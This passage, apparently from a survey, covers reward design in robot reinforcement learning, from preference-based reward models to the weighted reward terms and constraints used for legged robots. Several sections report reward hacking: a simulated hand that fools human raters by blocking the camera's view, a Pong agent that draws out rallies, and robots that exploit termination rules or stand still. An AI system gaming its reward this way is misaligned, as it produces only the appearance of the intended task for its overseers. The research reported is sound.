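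Kalashnikov and colleagues also wrote a program by hand to collect the first data, because random movements hardly ever picked anything up. The program succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. They also subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each step to encourage speed. In a comparison on stored data, policies that received only the camera image succeeded 53% of the time without this penalty and 63% with it. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, which also favours quick success, reduced the rate to 28%. Adding the gripper's height and status to the image, without the penalty, raised the success rate from 53% to 70%.

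Dropping an object is a good test of a grasp because the result is visible and easy to compute. A program that decides whether a cloth hangs properly over a box would be much harder to write, though a person can tell at a glance.

### Rewards learned from people's judgements

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on such judgements. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that gives every step a number. If the numbers in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is assumed to be

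*P* = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)].

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the model's rewards and produces new clips for people to compare.

Training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the hand-written reward across eight simulated control tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which it isn't obvious how to write a reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, people's choices worked better than artificial ones based on the hand-written reward, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which made the instructions part of the specification.

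A reward model can be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons as the policy changes.

OpenAI showed another failure when it announced this work in 2017. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. When the hand moved between the camera and the object, it only appeared to be grasping it, but people approved of these clips and the policy learned to produce them. The reward model had learned people's choices correctly, but the choices were mistaken, and more comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI added visual cues to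 the video that made depth easier to judge. Although this is a single case, it is clear evidence that a policy can hack a learned reward, not only a hand-written one.

Singh and colleagues learned rewards for a real robot arm directly from its camera images. The user supplied pictures of the finished task, such as a book on a shelf, and a classifier learned to estimate the probability *p* that an image showed success. The reward was log *p*. Raising *p* from 1% to 10% increases the reward as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so the reward can guide the robot long before it succeeds.

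A policy trained this way will favour actions that lead to failures with a high *p*, but it will not be drawn to successes that the classifier misses. Singh and colleagues therefore had the program pause at regular intervals and show the user the recent image with the highest *p*, and the user said whether it was a success. They had also tried picking the images that the classifier was least sure about, but this worked less well. They used other images from the robot's practice as examples of failure.

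The arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object, with 25 to 75 of these questions and one to four hours of practice per task. Christiano and colleagues' method had needed hundreds of comparisons and tens of millions of simulated steps. But Singh and colleagues' users also judged from camera images, so an arrangement that only looked right from the camera's angle could have earned a high reward.

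Each of these reward models served a single task. Researchers have since developed reward models that can be used for many tasks, such as the vision-language models in *RoboReward* (2026). Other researchers moved training into simulators, where a hand-written reward can use the position of anything in the scene.

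## From 2017: choosing observations, actions and simulators

From about 2017, several groups trained robots repeatedly in simulators, keeping the reward and the learning algorithm fixed and changing one other part of the design each time. They found that the choice of actions, observations or starting positions sometimes determined whether the robot learned anything.

### Torques or target angles

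*Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016; final version 2017) compared four kinds of action on simulated figures that moved in a vertical plane: a biped with 7 rigid parts, a raptor with 19 and a dog with 21. Each figure had to imitate a reference motion, and the reward was a weighted sum of five measures of how closely it did so.

The policy issued a command 60 times a second. In one version the commands were torques, which stayed constant until the next command. In another they were target angles for the joints, and a simple controller turned each angle into a torque:

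τ = *k*(*q*\* − *q*) − *d*ω,

where *q* is the joint's angle, *q*\* is the target and ω is the joint's speed. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second damps the motion. Engineers choose the stiffness *k* and the damping *d*.

Suppose *k* is 50 newton-metres per radian, and a stationary joint is at 0.5 radians with a target of 0.7. The torque is 50 × 0.2 = 10 newton-metres. If a knock pushes the joint back to 0.4, the spring term rises to 15 before the policy issues a new command. But if the joint supports a load of 10 newton-metres, it comes to rest at 0.5, short of its target. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore compares the controller to elastic strings and treats the target angles as intermediate quantities rather than positions to reach.

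Of the other two versions, one used target velocities and the other used the activation of simulated muscles. The table gives the final scores for four of the seven motions, where 1 is the highest possible reward.

| Motion | Torques | Target angles | Target velocities | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walking | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Biped running | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Raptor running | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
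| Dog rearing up | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Target angles were best or close to best on all seven motions, and gave the fastest learning on five. Torques did worst on three of the four raptor and dog motions, and their scores fell more sharply when the policy issued fewer commands per second. The muscles gave the most natural movement, but the scores mostly didn't reflect this because the reward measured only similarity to the reference.

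Torques did surprisingly well in one case, where the dog coped with bumpy ground despite moving with an unnatural jitter. An episode ended early only if the trunk touched the ground for an extended period, and Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter kept the dog from staying down long enough. If so, the policy was exploiting the fall-detection rule, which is not part of the reward formula.

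Most researchers who train four-legged robots now use target joint angles as actions, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*. But the advantage depends on the task. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated figures to move forwards without a reference motion. Target angles often sped up early learning, but training could settle on a lower reward than with torques. One reason is that the reward included a bonus for not falling, and constant target angles can hold a standing posture, so a policy could find that posture early and stay in it. Reda and colleagues also point out that the designers of these benchmark tasks had tuned the rewards and starting positions for torques.

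The size of the bonus mattered too. On a two-legged figure, they tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and compared the resulting policies without counting the bonus. The figure fell forwards with no bonus, walked with a bonus of 1, and balanced without taking a step with a bonus of 5.

### What the policy receives

Reda and colleagues also added and removed observations. A humanoid learned faster when it received the positions of its joints in space as well as their angles, although the positions can be calculated from the rest of the state. Removing the ground-contact signals worsened results for a four-legged figure with six possible points of contact but made no difference for three simpler figures.

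Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning*, compared camera images with the true positions of the robot and its target as inputs. The reward was 1 for reaching the target, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. For a simulated mobile robot in a plane, the average return was almost the same, 234 with positions and 232 with images. Positions gave higher average returns than images for the other two robots, 4.2 against 2.6 for an arm with a randomly placed target and 244 against 185 for a wheeled robot that can move in any direction.

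Raffin and colleagues recovered most of this loss by learning a compact description of the images before training the policy. They recorded 20,000 steps of random movement and trained a network to turn each image into 200 numbers. The network learned two of these by predicting which action the robot had just taken, which made them follow the robot's own position. It learned the other 198 by reconstructing the image and predicting the reward, which helped them represent the target. Policies that received these numbers scored 3.7 with the arm and 238 with the wheeled robot. A network with random weights did even better with the arm, at 4.1, but scored only 202 with the wheeled robot. Raffin and colleagues suggest that random features preserve enough information when the scene is simple.

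### Where episodes start and stop

In most of the benchmarks that Reda and colleagues examined, every episode started from nearly the same posture. A two-legged figure trained this way scored 2,459 from its usual start, but only 644 when each starting joint angle was drawn at random from 30% of its range. A policy trained with such varied starts scored 2,359 on them. When starts were drawn from the full range, the first policy scored 10 and one trained with varied starts scored 585. The wider range made the task harder to learn, but testing only from the usual start had hidden how poorly the first policy handled other postures.

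Time limits cause a less visible problem. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for running, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it could run forever, each step would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But if the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the last step is worth only 1, so the learner receives contradictory values for a state that also occurred earlier in the run. The learner can avoid this by adding the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, as it does at every other step. This markedly improved results for two of the figures, which reached the time limit more often than the others.

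The choice of goals can also make a task look easier than it is. *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?* (Lewis, Moll and Kavraki, 2019) studied a simulated UR5, a common industrial arm, that had two seconds to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. They noticed that published versions of this task drew their targets from a small region above a table, and that the papers often didn't mention this. They changed the region while keeping the algorithm and the reward fixed. The arm also started from a different posture when the targets could be anywhere, so the cleanest comparison is among the three restricted regions.

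| Where the targets were | Approximate success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Anywhere the arm can reach | 40% |
| Less than 0.4 m above the surface it stands on | 20% |
| A box that includes the arm's base | 20% |
| A smaller box, 0.5 m in front of the base | Nearly 100% |

The arm learned the task in the last region within about 1,000 of its 20,000 training episodes, though in one run it later lost the skill. The region's location mattered more than its size, since making this box more than twice as tall barely changed the result. It was also the region most like those in the published benchmarks. Lewis and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so another might perform better in the full workspace.

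Their reward also shows how the meaning of a term depends on the choice of actions. It was

*r* = −distance − ‖*a*‖² + (100 if the hand is at the target).

The middle term penalizes effort when *a* is a vector of torques. Here *a* was a vector of target joint angles, so the term penalized postures far from zero, even when the arm was still. In the arm's starting posture for the restricted regions, with two joints at 90 and 45 degrees, the penalty for commanding the arm to hold its position is about 3.1 per step if the angles are in radians. The distance penalty can never be that large, because the arm reaches only about a metre. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge the objection and say they kept the term by analogy with torque control.

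Designers can also shape behaviour through the environment instead of adding reward terms. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies on varied terrain and obstacles with a simple reward based on forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn without a specific reward for jumping or crouching, though people still had to design the terrain.

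### Environment shaping

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, call all this work environment shaping. The term covers the hand-made choices of reward, observations, actions, starting states, goals and rules for ending an episode that make a task learnable. They argue that this work is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on many different robot tasks. They observe that engineers often run a standard algorithm with its default settings and spend their time adjusting the environment.

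To support the argument, they took three tasks from a popular simulator and removed one piece of shaping at a time. The tasks were turning an object in a robot hand, making a humanoid run, and making ANYmal, a four-legged robot, follow speed commands. They scored every policy in a version of its task with no shaping. The score scales differ between columns.

| What they removed | Hand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
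|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Dense reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Designed actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Designed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early end to failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

For the humanoid, the dense reward mattered much less than the actions and observations. The designed actions were torques that the designers had only scaled, yet removing the scaling eliminated almost all of the score. Without designed observations, the policies received the simulator's entire raw state, and all three did far worse despite having more information.

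Some shaping did not help. ANYmal did slightly better with a single starting state. Ending failed episodes early made almost no difference to ANYmal, although Park and colleagues write that it helped in all three tasks. The hand scored much higher when it practised only one goal, probably because the unshaped test also used only one.

The table may overstate how much each part matters on its own, because the designers had tuned the parts to work together. Park and colleagues found evidence that the parts depend on each other. When they searched for good designs by improving one part at a time, choosing from the human designers' solutions, the search could get stuck at designs that could be improved only by changing two or more parts at once. They also tried Eureka, a program in which a language model writes and revises reward code. On the ANYmal task, Eureka matched the human design's score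 (0.973) when it wrote only the reward, only the observations or only the actions. Its score fell to 0.536 when it wrote the reward and the actions together, and to 0.196 when it wrote the reward and the observations. When it had to write all three, it produced no working code.

Park and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined the true objective correctly. They study experimentally how to make a task learnable and leave open how to specify the right task.

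### Tasks that no reward can express

The choice of state also limits which tasks a reward function can specify. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be specified by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Nearly all rewards in robot learning have this form.

In a version of one of their examples, a robot takes one part from a left tray and then one from a right tray. Each tray holds red and blue parts, and the robot needs one of each colour, in either order. The state records only which tray the robot is at. The rewards are *a* for red and *b* for blue at the left tray, and *c* for red and *d* for blue at the right tray.

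| Parts taken | Acceptable? | Total reward | Total reward with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | *a* + *d* | 1 |
| Blue, then red | Yes | *b* + *c* | 1 |
| Red, then red | No | *a* + *c* | 0 |
| Blue, then blue | No | *b* + *d* | 0 |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not help, because it multiplies *c* and *d* by the same factor in every row.

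Adding the colour of the first part to the state fixes this. The designer can then give a reward of 1 at the right tray for taking the other colour and 0 for taking the same one, which produces the last column. A camera that shows the first part in the robot's box would work as well as memory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later repaired their example by constructing a new state.

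How much this matters depends on the task. A designer who is content with "red, then blue" can set *a* and *d* to 1 and the others to 0. The difficulty arises because two behaviours are acceptable and mixtures of them are not. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that, under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Such failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given task or reports that there is none, but it needs full descriptions of the environment and the acceptable policies, which nobody has for a robot with camera images.

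Leaving memory out of the state does more harm when the robot needs it to act well. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for serving food only if the robot's hands are clean. If the state doesn't record whether they are clean, the same action in the same state earns the reward only some of the time, and the policy can't make washing depend on whether the hands are dirty.

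One systematic way to add memory is a reward machine, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. For the trays, the stages would be "nothing taken", "red taken" and "blue taken". The policy receives the current stage as an extra observation, and the reward can depend on that stage. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a reward machine can express any rule about the past that a finite set of patterns called regular expressions can describe. It could not express a rule that requires equal numbers of red and blue parts over an unlimited time, because a finite diagram cannot keep an unlimited count.

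Engineers normally write both the diagram and a function that detects its events, such as a red part leaving the tray. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) instead used a language model to write the diagram from a description of the task and a vision-language model to detect the events in images. A false detection could advance the machine too early, so the program tracks the probability of each stage. It also uses physical constraints. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it opens, an image that looks like an open drawer cannot by itself complete the task. In three simulated settings, this method succeeded more often than other rewards based on vision-language models.

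### From written physics to learned world models

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A designer who uses one reward formula in a simulator and on a real robot is therefore assuming that the two are similar enough for the formula to suit both. This assumption is separate from whether the policy will transfer.

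Transitions usually come from simulators with hand-written physics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed systems that worked on real robots and graded their maturity, from limited laboratory tests to commercial products. The more mature systems had often trained only in simulation. Training only in simulation works particularly well for walking and navigation, where the dynamics are relatively stable and easy to simulate. It also works for handling objects if engineers can design a dense reward in advance, as they can for grasping or assembly, but it has had less success with varied pick-and-place tasks.

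Cluttered scenes are hard even to set up in a simulator. Park and colleagues describe a loaded dishwasher in which randomly changing the dishes' positions usually leaves some of them overlapping. For bins full of objects, engineers instead drop the objects from a height and let the simulator settle them. If the simulator handles contact badly, a policy may learn to earn reward by using forces that a real object would never produce, and the fault appears only when the policy runs on the robot.

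A common precaution is domain randomisation, in which the program varies masses, friction, delays and other physical parameters between episodes. Suppose a robot must push a block so that it slides 40 cm. The distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is the initial speed and μ the friction coefficient. If the simulator always uses μ = 0.4, the best speed is 1.77 metres per second. At that speed, the block would slide 53 cm on a real table with μ = 0.3.

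If the simulator instead chooses a friction coefficient of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the reward penalizes the squared error, the best single speed falls to about 1.70 metres per second, and the block slides 49, 37 or 29 cm. The largest error drops from 13 cm to 11 cm, but the shove is no longer exact for any of the three tables. Lee calls this the trade-off between robustness and precision. A policy that pushes the block continuously could do better if its observations include enough recent history, because the block's early motion reveals the friction.

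Engineers who randomise a simulator also choose which parameters to vary and how widely. Varying the friction discourages a policy from relying on one exact value, but the policy can still exploit an error that every version of the simulator shares, such as leaving out the play in a gearbox.

Engineers can also replace part of the physics code with a model fitted to measurements, as they did for ANYmal's motors, or learn the whole transition model, as PILCO did for a few variables. A world model is a neural network that learns the transitions for richer observations, such as camera images, usually by predicting a compressed version of them. Many world models also predict the reward, so engineers can train the policy entirely on predicted sequences. *The Duality of Generative AI and Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Moroncelli, Soni and colleagues, 2024) reviews 169 papers, with coverage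 up to February 2025, and lists world models and video-prediction models among the five main kinds of generative model that researchers use as tools for robot reinforcement learning.

A world model needs no equations for cloth or a full dishwasher, but a policy can exploit its errors, as with any learned model. If the recordings never show an arm hitting the table, the model may predict that the hand can pass through the table to reach a cup underneath. When the network also predicts the reward, the policy can exploit errors in that prediction too, even if the original reward function is correct. Correcting these errors takes new trials on the real robot, as it did with the aerobatic helicopter.

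World models therefore have to compete with simulators that take little compute to run and already work well for some tasks. In Tang and colleagues' survey, model-free algorithms are most common in walking and navigation, the areas with the most mature systems. Park and colleagues noted in 2024 that robots could learn to walk by practising in the real world, but that the best controllers still came from simulation.

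## From 2019: walking robots and weighted lists of reward terms

Hand-written rewards have worked best for walking. ANYmal, Unitree's G1 humanoid, Booster's T1 and Figure's Figure 02 have all walked using policies trained in simulation with rewards that engineers wrote term by term. ANYmal's policy, the earliest of these, outperformed the best controller that engineers had built for the same robot.

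Walking suits this approach because a simulator can compute almost anything a designer might want to score, such as the speed of the body or the torque in a knee. Performance on the task can also be measured at every time step, as the difference between the robot's speed and the speed the operator commanded. But a robot can match the commanded speed while stamping, shaking or straining its motors, so designers add a weighted term to penalize each of these faults.

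### ANYmal in 2019

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses ANYmal, a 32 kg four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, with three motors in each leg. Standard physics equations describe its rigid parts well, but not its motors, which drive the joints through springs and respond with delays that depend on several layers of software.

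The team therefore wrote the physics of the body by hand and learned a model of the motors from data. They recorded all 12 motors for less than four minutes while the robot stepped and someone pushed it, collecting over a million samples. A small neural network learned to predict each joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the target angle, both at the current moment and at two moments just before. On data from walking policies, its average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumed motors respond instantly. Policies trained with the instant-response model could not take one step on the real robot without falling, and neither could policies trained with a hand-built motor model that the team had spent more than a week tuning.

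The policy set target joint angles, and its cost function had eight terms. Two penalized errors in the body's velocity and turning rate. The other six penalized torque, joint speed, tilting, abrupt changes in torque, feet that slid on the ground, and feet that swung at a height other than 7 cm. The foot-height term specifies how the robot should walk.

Hwangbo and colleagues found that low penalties on torque and joint speed produced unnatural movement, while high ones produced a robot that just stood there. They solved this by phasing the penalties in. They multiplied the six penalties by a factor *k* that started at 0.3 and changed after each round of training according to

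*k* ← *k*^0.997.

This gives about 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learned to follow commands and then to do so gently. The practice has since become common enough that Lee's 2026 course notes have a section on "reward curricula".

Training took four hours on an ordinary computer. With random commands, the learned policy's average velocity error on the real robot was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller, and it used less torque and power. A second policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. These results depended on the whole system, including the motor model, and not on the reward alone. But they show that a list of hand-weighted terms can be good enough to train a policy that outperforms controllers developed through years of conventional engineering.

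A third policy got the fallen robot back on its feet from all nine poses the team tried. Its cost function had 11 terms and took about a week to develop, compared with about two days for walking. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks. Most of the extra time went on safety, because hard impacts and fast-swinging legs are difficult to express as costs, although the person doing the work was also new to real robots. Most teams may need more than two days for walking. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), which Hwangbo co-wrote, reports that tuning the rewards for a walking robot often takes several months.

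### Nine terms and four thousand robots

Tuning is slow partly because a designer has to train a policy to find out what a new weight does. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, greatly shortened the training. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics card and ran the learning algorithm on the same card. The robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and obstacles in under twenty. The longer run contained about 147 million steps, or 34 days of experience for one robot.

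Each simulated robot started on easy terrain. If it walked off the edge of its patch, the program moved it to a harder one. If it covered less than half the distance its command called for, the program moved it to an easier one. Step heights increased with difficulty, from 5 to 20 cm.

The reward had nine terms. The program multiplied every weight by the time step, 0.02 seconds. The table leaves out this factor because it scales all the terms equally.

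| Term | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 1 | Go where the operator says |
| Commanded turning rate | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 0.5 | Turn as the operator says |
| Vertical speed | −speed² | 4 | Stop the body bouncing |
| Roll and pitch | −(rate of rotation)² | 0.05 | Stop the body rocking |
| Joint motion | −(accelerations² + speeds²) | 0.001 | Move smoothly |
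| Joint torque | −torques² | 0.00002 | Avoid straining the motors |
| Action rate | −(rate of change of target angles)² | 0.25 | Avoid jerky commands |
| Collisions | −number of collisions | 0.001 | Keep knees and shins off the ground, and feet off vertical surfaces |
| Time in the air | Sum over the feet of (seconds in the air − 0.5) | 2 | Take longer steps, which look better |

The weights are a poor measure of which terms matter, because the terms have different units. Suppose each of the 12 motors produces 20 newton-metres. The squared torques add up to 4,800, which gives a penalty of 0.096. A body that rises at 0.1 metres per second incurs a penalty of 0.04. The torque penalty is more than twice as large, although its weight is 200,000 times smaller.

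No term in the list specifies a gait, yet the robot always ended up trotting. Its gait often had flaws, such as a dragging leg or a body held too high or too low, and Rudin and colleagues had to tune the weights to get a policy fit for the real robot. With that policy, the robot climbed stairs and crossed obstacles, though they limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second because its map of the terrain was imperfect.

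The same weights worked unchanged for an older ANYmal and for an ANYmal carrying an arm. The much lighter Unitree A1 needed smaller torque penalties, among other changes. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed a tenth term that rewarded standing on one foot. So a list can carry over between similar robots, but a different robot may need new terms as well as new weights.

### When standing still beats walking

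The velocity term explains why a robot may refuse to walk. Suppose the command is 0.5 metres per second straight ahead. A robot that follows it perfectly earns exp(0) = 1 per step from this term. A motionless robot has an error of 0.5 and earns

exp(−0.5² / 0.25) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37.

Walking and standing still earn the same reward for not turning. If we ignore the air-time term and the small penalty for holding a posture, walking is better only if its penalties total less than 0.63 per step. Above that, standing still is the best policy, and a better learning algorithm will not change that.

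The margin depends heavily on the command.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Reward for standing still | Penalties at which standing still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A designer who tests only fast walking commands could miss the problem, since the same policy may walk well at 1 metre per second but fail to respond to a command to move forwards very slowly.

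A narrower bell curve would reduce the reward for standing still. With 0.05 in place of 0.25, the motionless robot receives only 0.007 at a command of 0.5. But the narrower curve also adds less reward when the robot starts to move. Going from rest to 0.1 metres per second raises the reward by 0.16 with the wide curve and by 0.03 with the narrow one.

A learner can also get stuck standing still when another policy would earn more. Suppose a skilled walk costs 0.3 in penalties and a beginner's clumsy walk costs 0.8. The skilled walk earns 0.7, well above the 0.37 for standing still, but the clumsy one earns at most 0.2, so the learner has a reason to stop walking before it becomes skilled. If the penalties start at 30% of their final size, as they did for ANYmal, the clumsy walk costs only 0.24 and can earn 0.76. Using target joint angles as actions makes standing still easier to find, as it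 did for Reda and colleagues' figures.

### When falling early beats staying up

The bell-shaped velocity term is itself a remedy for something worse. Imagine that the designer had used −error² instead. Every term (again leaving air time aside) would then be a penalty, and no behaviour could earn more than zero. Suppose that the best possible walk costs 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever returns

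−0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = −20.

A robot that stands still when commanded to move at 0.5 metres per second receives −0.25 per step, for a return of −25. A fall ends the episode with no further reward or penalty, so a robot that falls immediately gets a return of about 0. Falling is the best policy, for the same reason as it was for the bicycle that received −1 per step and no reward for arriving.

Hwangbo and colleagues say they use a bounded curve because an untrained robot is far from its commanded velocity, so an unbounded penalty is largest at the start of training, when the robot has most to gain from ending the episode. Under the bell curve, the motionless robot earns 0.37 per step, for a return of 37 over unlimited time, so falling no longer increases its return. However, the robot can now earn a fair amount of reward by standing still.

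Designers have other remedies, each of which requires choosing a number. One is to add a penalty for falling. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to make walking better than falling immediately, and even more for a discount factor closer to 1. Hwangbo and colleagues fixed the penalty at 1 and tuned the other terms around it, since only the ratios between terms matter.

Another is a bonus for every time step the robot stays up. A bonus of 0.3 would raise the best walk's −0.2 to +0.1. Standing and walking both earn the bonus, but a walking robot is more likely to fall and lose all its future bonuses. That is probably why Reda and colleagues' two-legged figure stopped walking when its bonus was too high.

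A third remedy is to rule out negative totals. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, a page of documentation for a legged-robot training framework, lists a setting, on by default, for using only positive rewards. If a program does this by replacing each negative total with zero, falling can never earn more reward than staying up. But a slightly bad step and a terrible one can then both get zero, and a list made only of penalties would give the learner nothing to learn from.

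### Copying recorded human motion

Many of the terms in these lists exist to make the robot move naturally. A recording of a person already contains that information. *DeepMimic* (2018) used recordings to train animated characters in a physics simulator. Its imitation reward at each step was

*r* = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass,

where each part is a bell curve that equals 1 when the character matches the recording exactly. The widths of the curves matter as much as the weights. A single joint that is off by half a radian lowers the total by about 0.26 through the pose part, while a hand that is 10 cm out of place lowers it by about 0.05 through its own part.

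Two rules outside the reward were also crucial. Episodes began at random moments in the recording, so a character learning a backflip sometimes started in mid-air. Otherwise it would have had to learn the whole jump before discovering that a good landing is rewarded, and a jump with a bad landing gets less reward than no jump. An episode also ended when the torso or head hit the ground, and the character received no reward for the remaining time. Because the imitation reward is always positive, the character could only lose reward by ending an episode early.

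Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, brought this approach to a real Unitree G1. Their reward had four equally weighted tracking terms, for the positions, orientations, velocities and rotation rates of selected body parts. They added only three penalties, for joint-limit violations, jerky commands and self-collisions. With the same settings for every motion, their policies completed all 25 minutes-long recordings tested in simulation. On the real robot, they tested 29 difficult excerpts and some shorter motions, including two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn.

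The program also divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more training episodes near those where the robot often failed. The robot then learned three long routines in 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training, whereas without this method it still failed at a hard passage in each, such as a cartwheel, after 30,000 rounds.

Using seven terms without tuning them for each motion saves real effort, and cartwheels are good evidence that the method works. But the recording now specifies what the robot should do, and somebody has to choose it and adapt it to the robot's proportions. Liao and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a faithful copy. A push makes the robot drift from the recorded path, so they chose to compare its posture with the recording shifted to the robot's current position. A robot dancer that has to reach marked positions on a stage would need a different rule,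 and they offer an optional term for that.

A recording also contains no task. To make the robot go somewhere, Liao and colleagues trained a second model on the behaviour of walking policies. This was a diffusion model, which produces a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. An operator can steer it with a cost function written after training. For walking to a target at distance *d*, the cost at each predicted step was

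(1 − e^(−2*d*)) × *d*² + e^(−2*d*) × speed².

At 2 metres nearly all the weight is on distance, and at 10 cm about 80% of it is on speed, so the robot approaches and then stops. The objective is again written by hand, but the designer can change it without retraining anything. The robot must still be able to carry it out. In 50 trials of joystick control, the success rate was 80% when the model represented movement as positions of body parts and zero when it used joint angles.

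Companies mix the two kinds of reward. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for mimicking human walking, plus terms for commanded velocity, power consumption and robustness to pushes and rough ground, but doesn't give the weights of these terms. The company showed ten Figure 02 robots walking with the same network. This is evidence that the method transfers across robots of one model, but without failure rates it doesn't show how reliable the method is.

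### Limits in place of penalties

To weight a penalty on torque, the designer has to decide how much speed to give up for each newton-metre saved. Most engineers could more easily say how much torque the motor can take. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them specify that limit, and the program then finds the weight.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for its speed *v* and penalised for the power it uses, *v*². With a penalty weight of 1, it maximises *v* − *v*², which gives a speed of 0.5 and a power of 0.25. If a heavier robot uses 2*v*², the same weight lowers its best speed to 0.25 and its power to 0.125, even if its motors could take 0.25. If the designer sets a power limit of 0.25 instead of a fixed weight, the heavier robot moves at about 0.35 and uses all the power it is allowed. A common method raises the weight while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it while the robot is below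 the limit. In this example, the weight would settle at 1 for the first robot and about 0.71 for the second.

Kim and colleagues make essentially this argument for constraints. They trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with three reward terms and more than ten constraints, and changed only one reward weight between robots. Some limits, such as those on joint angles, can come from the file that describes the robot. The full specification is no shorter than Rudin and colleagues' nine terms, but most of its numbers have physical units and an engineer can look them up. Some constraints still prescribe a style of movement, such as trotting.

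Limits can make learning harder, because an untrained robot breaks many of them at once. In *CaT* (2024), each violation has a chance of ending the robot's future rewards. When the program enforced every limit strictly from the start, the robot learned nothing. One version treated the commanded velocity as a constraint instead of rewarding the robot for tracking it. That version crossed obstacles more successfully than the one with a tracking reward, but it broke more of the limits. The word "constraint" is therefore slightly misleading, because the learner still trades one limit against another during training.

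Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, replaced the reward entirely with constraints. Their robot at Sony, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from arbitrary poses. The constraints required each leg to finish within a millimetre and a thousandth of a radian of its target, the body to finish level and never touch the floor, the robot not to fall, and no hip to turn faster than 2 radians per second. The program adjusted the weights on these constraints automatically. The policy reached the target pose in simulation and also worked on the real robot, while policies trained with five hand-written rewards all failed to reach the pose.

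The comparison is limited evidence against hand-written rewards, because each of the five consisted of only a simple pose term and a penalty of 1 for falling. The reward that trained ANYmal to get back on its feet had 11 terms. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that some other reward might work. Their result still shows that a designer can specify a task without choosing weights if its end state can be described precisely.

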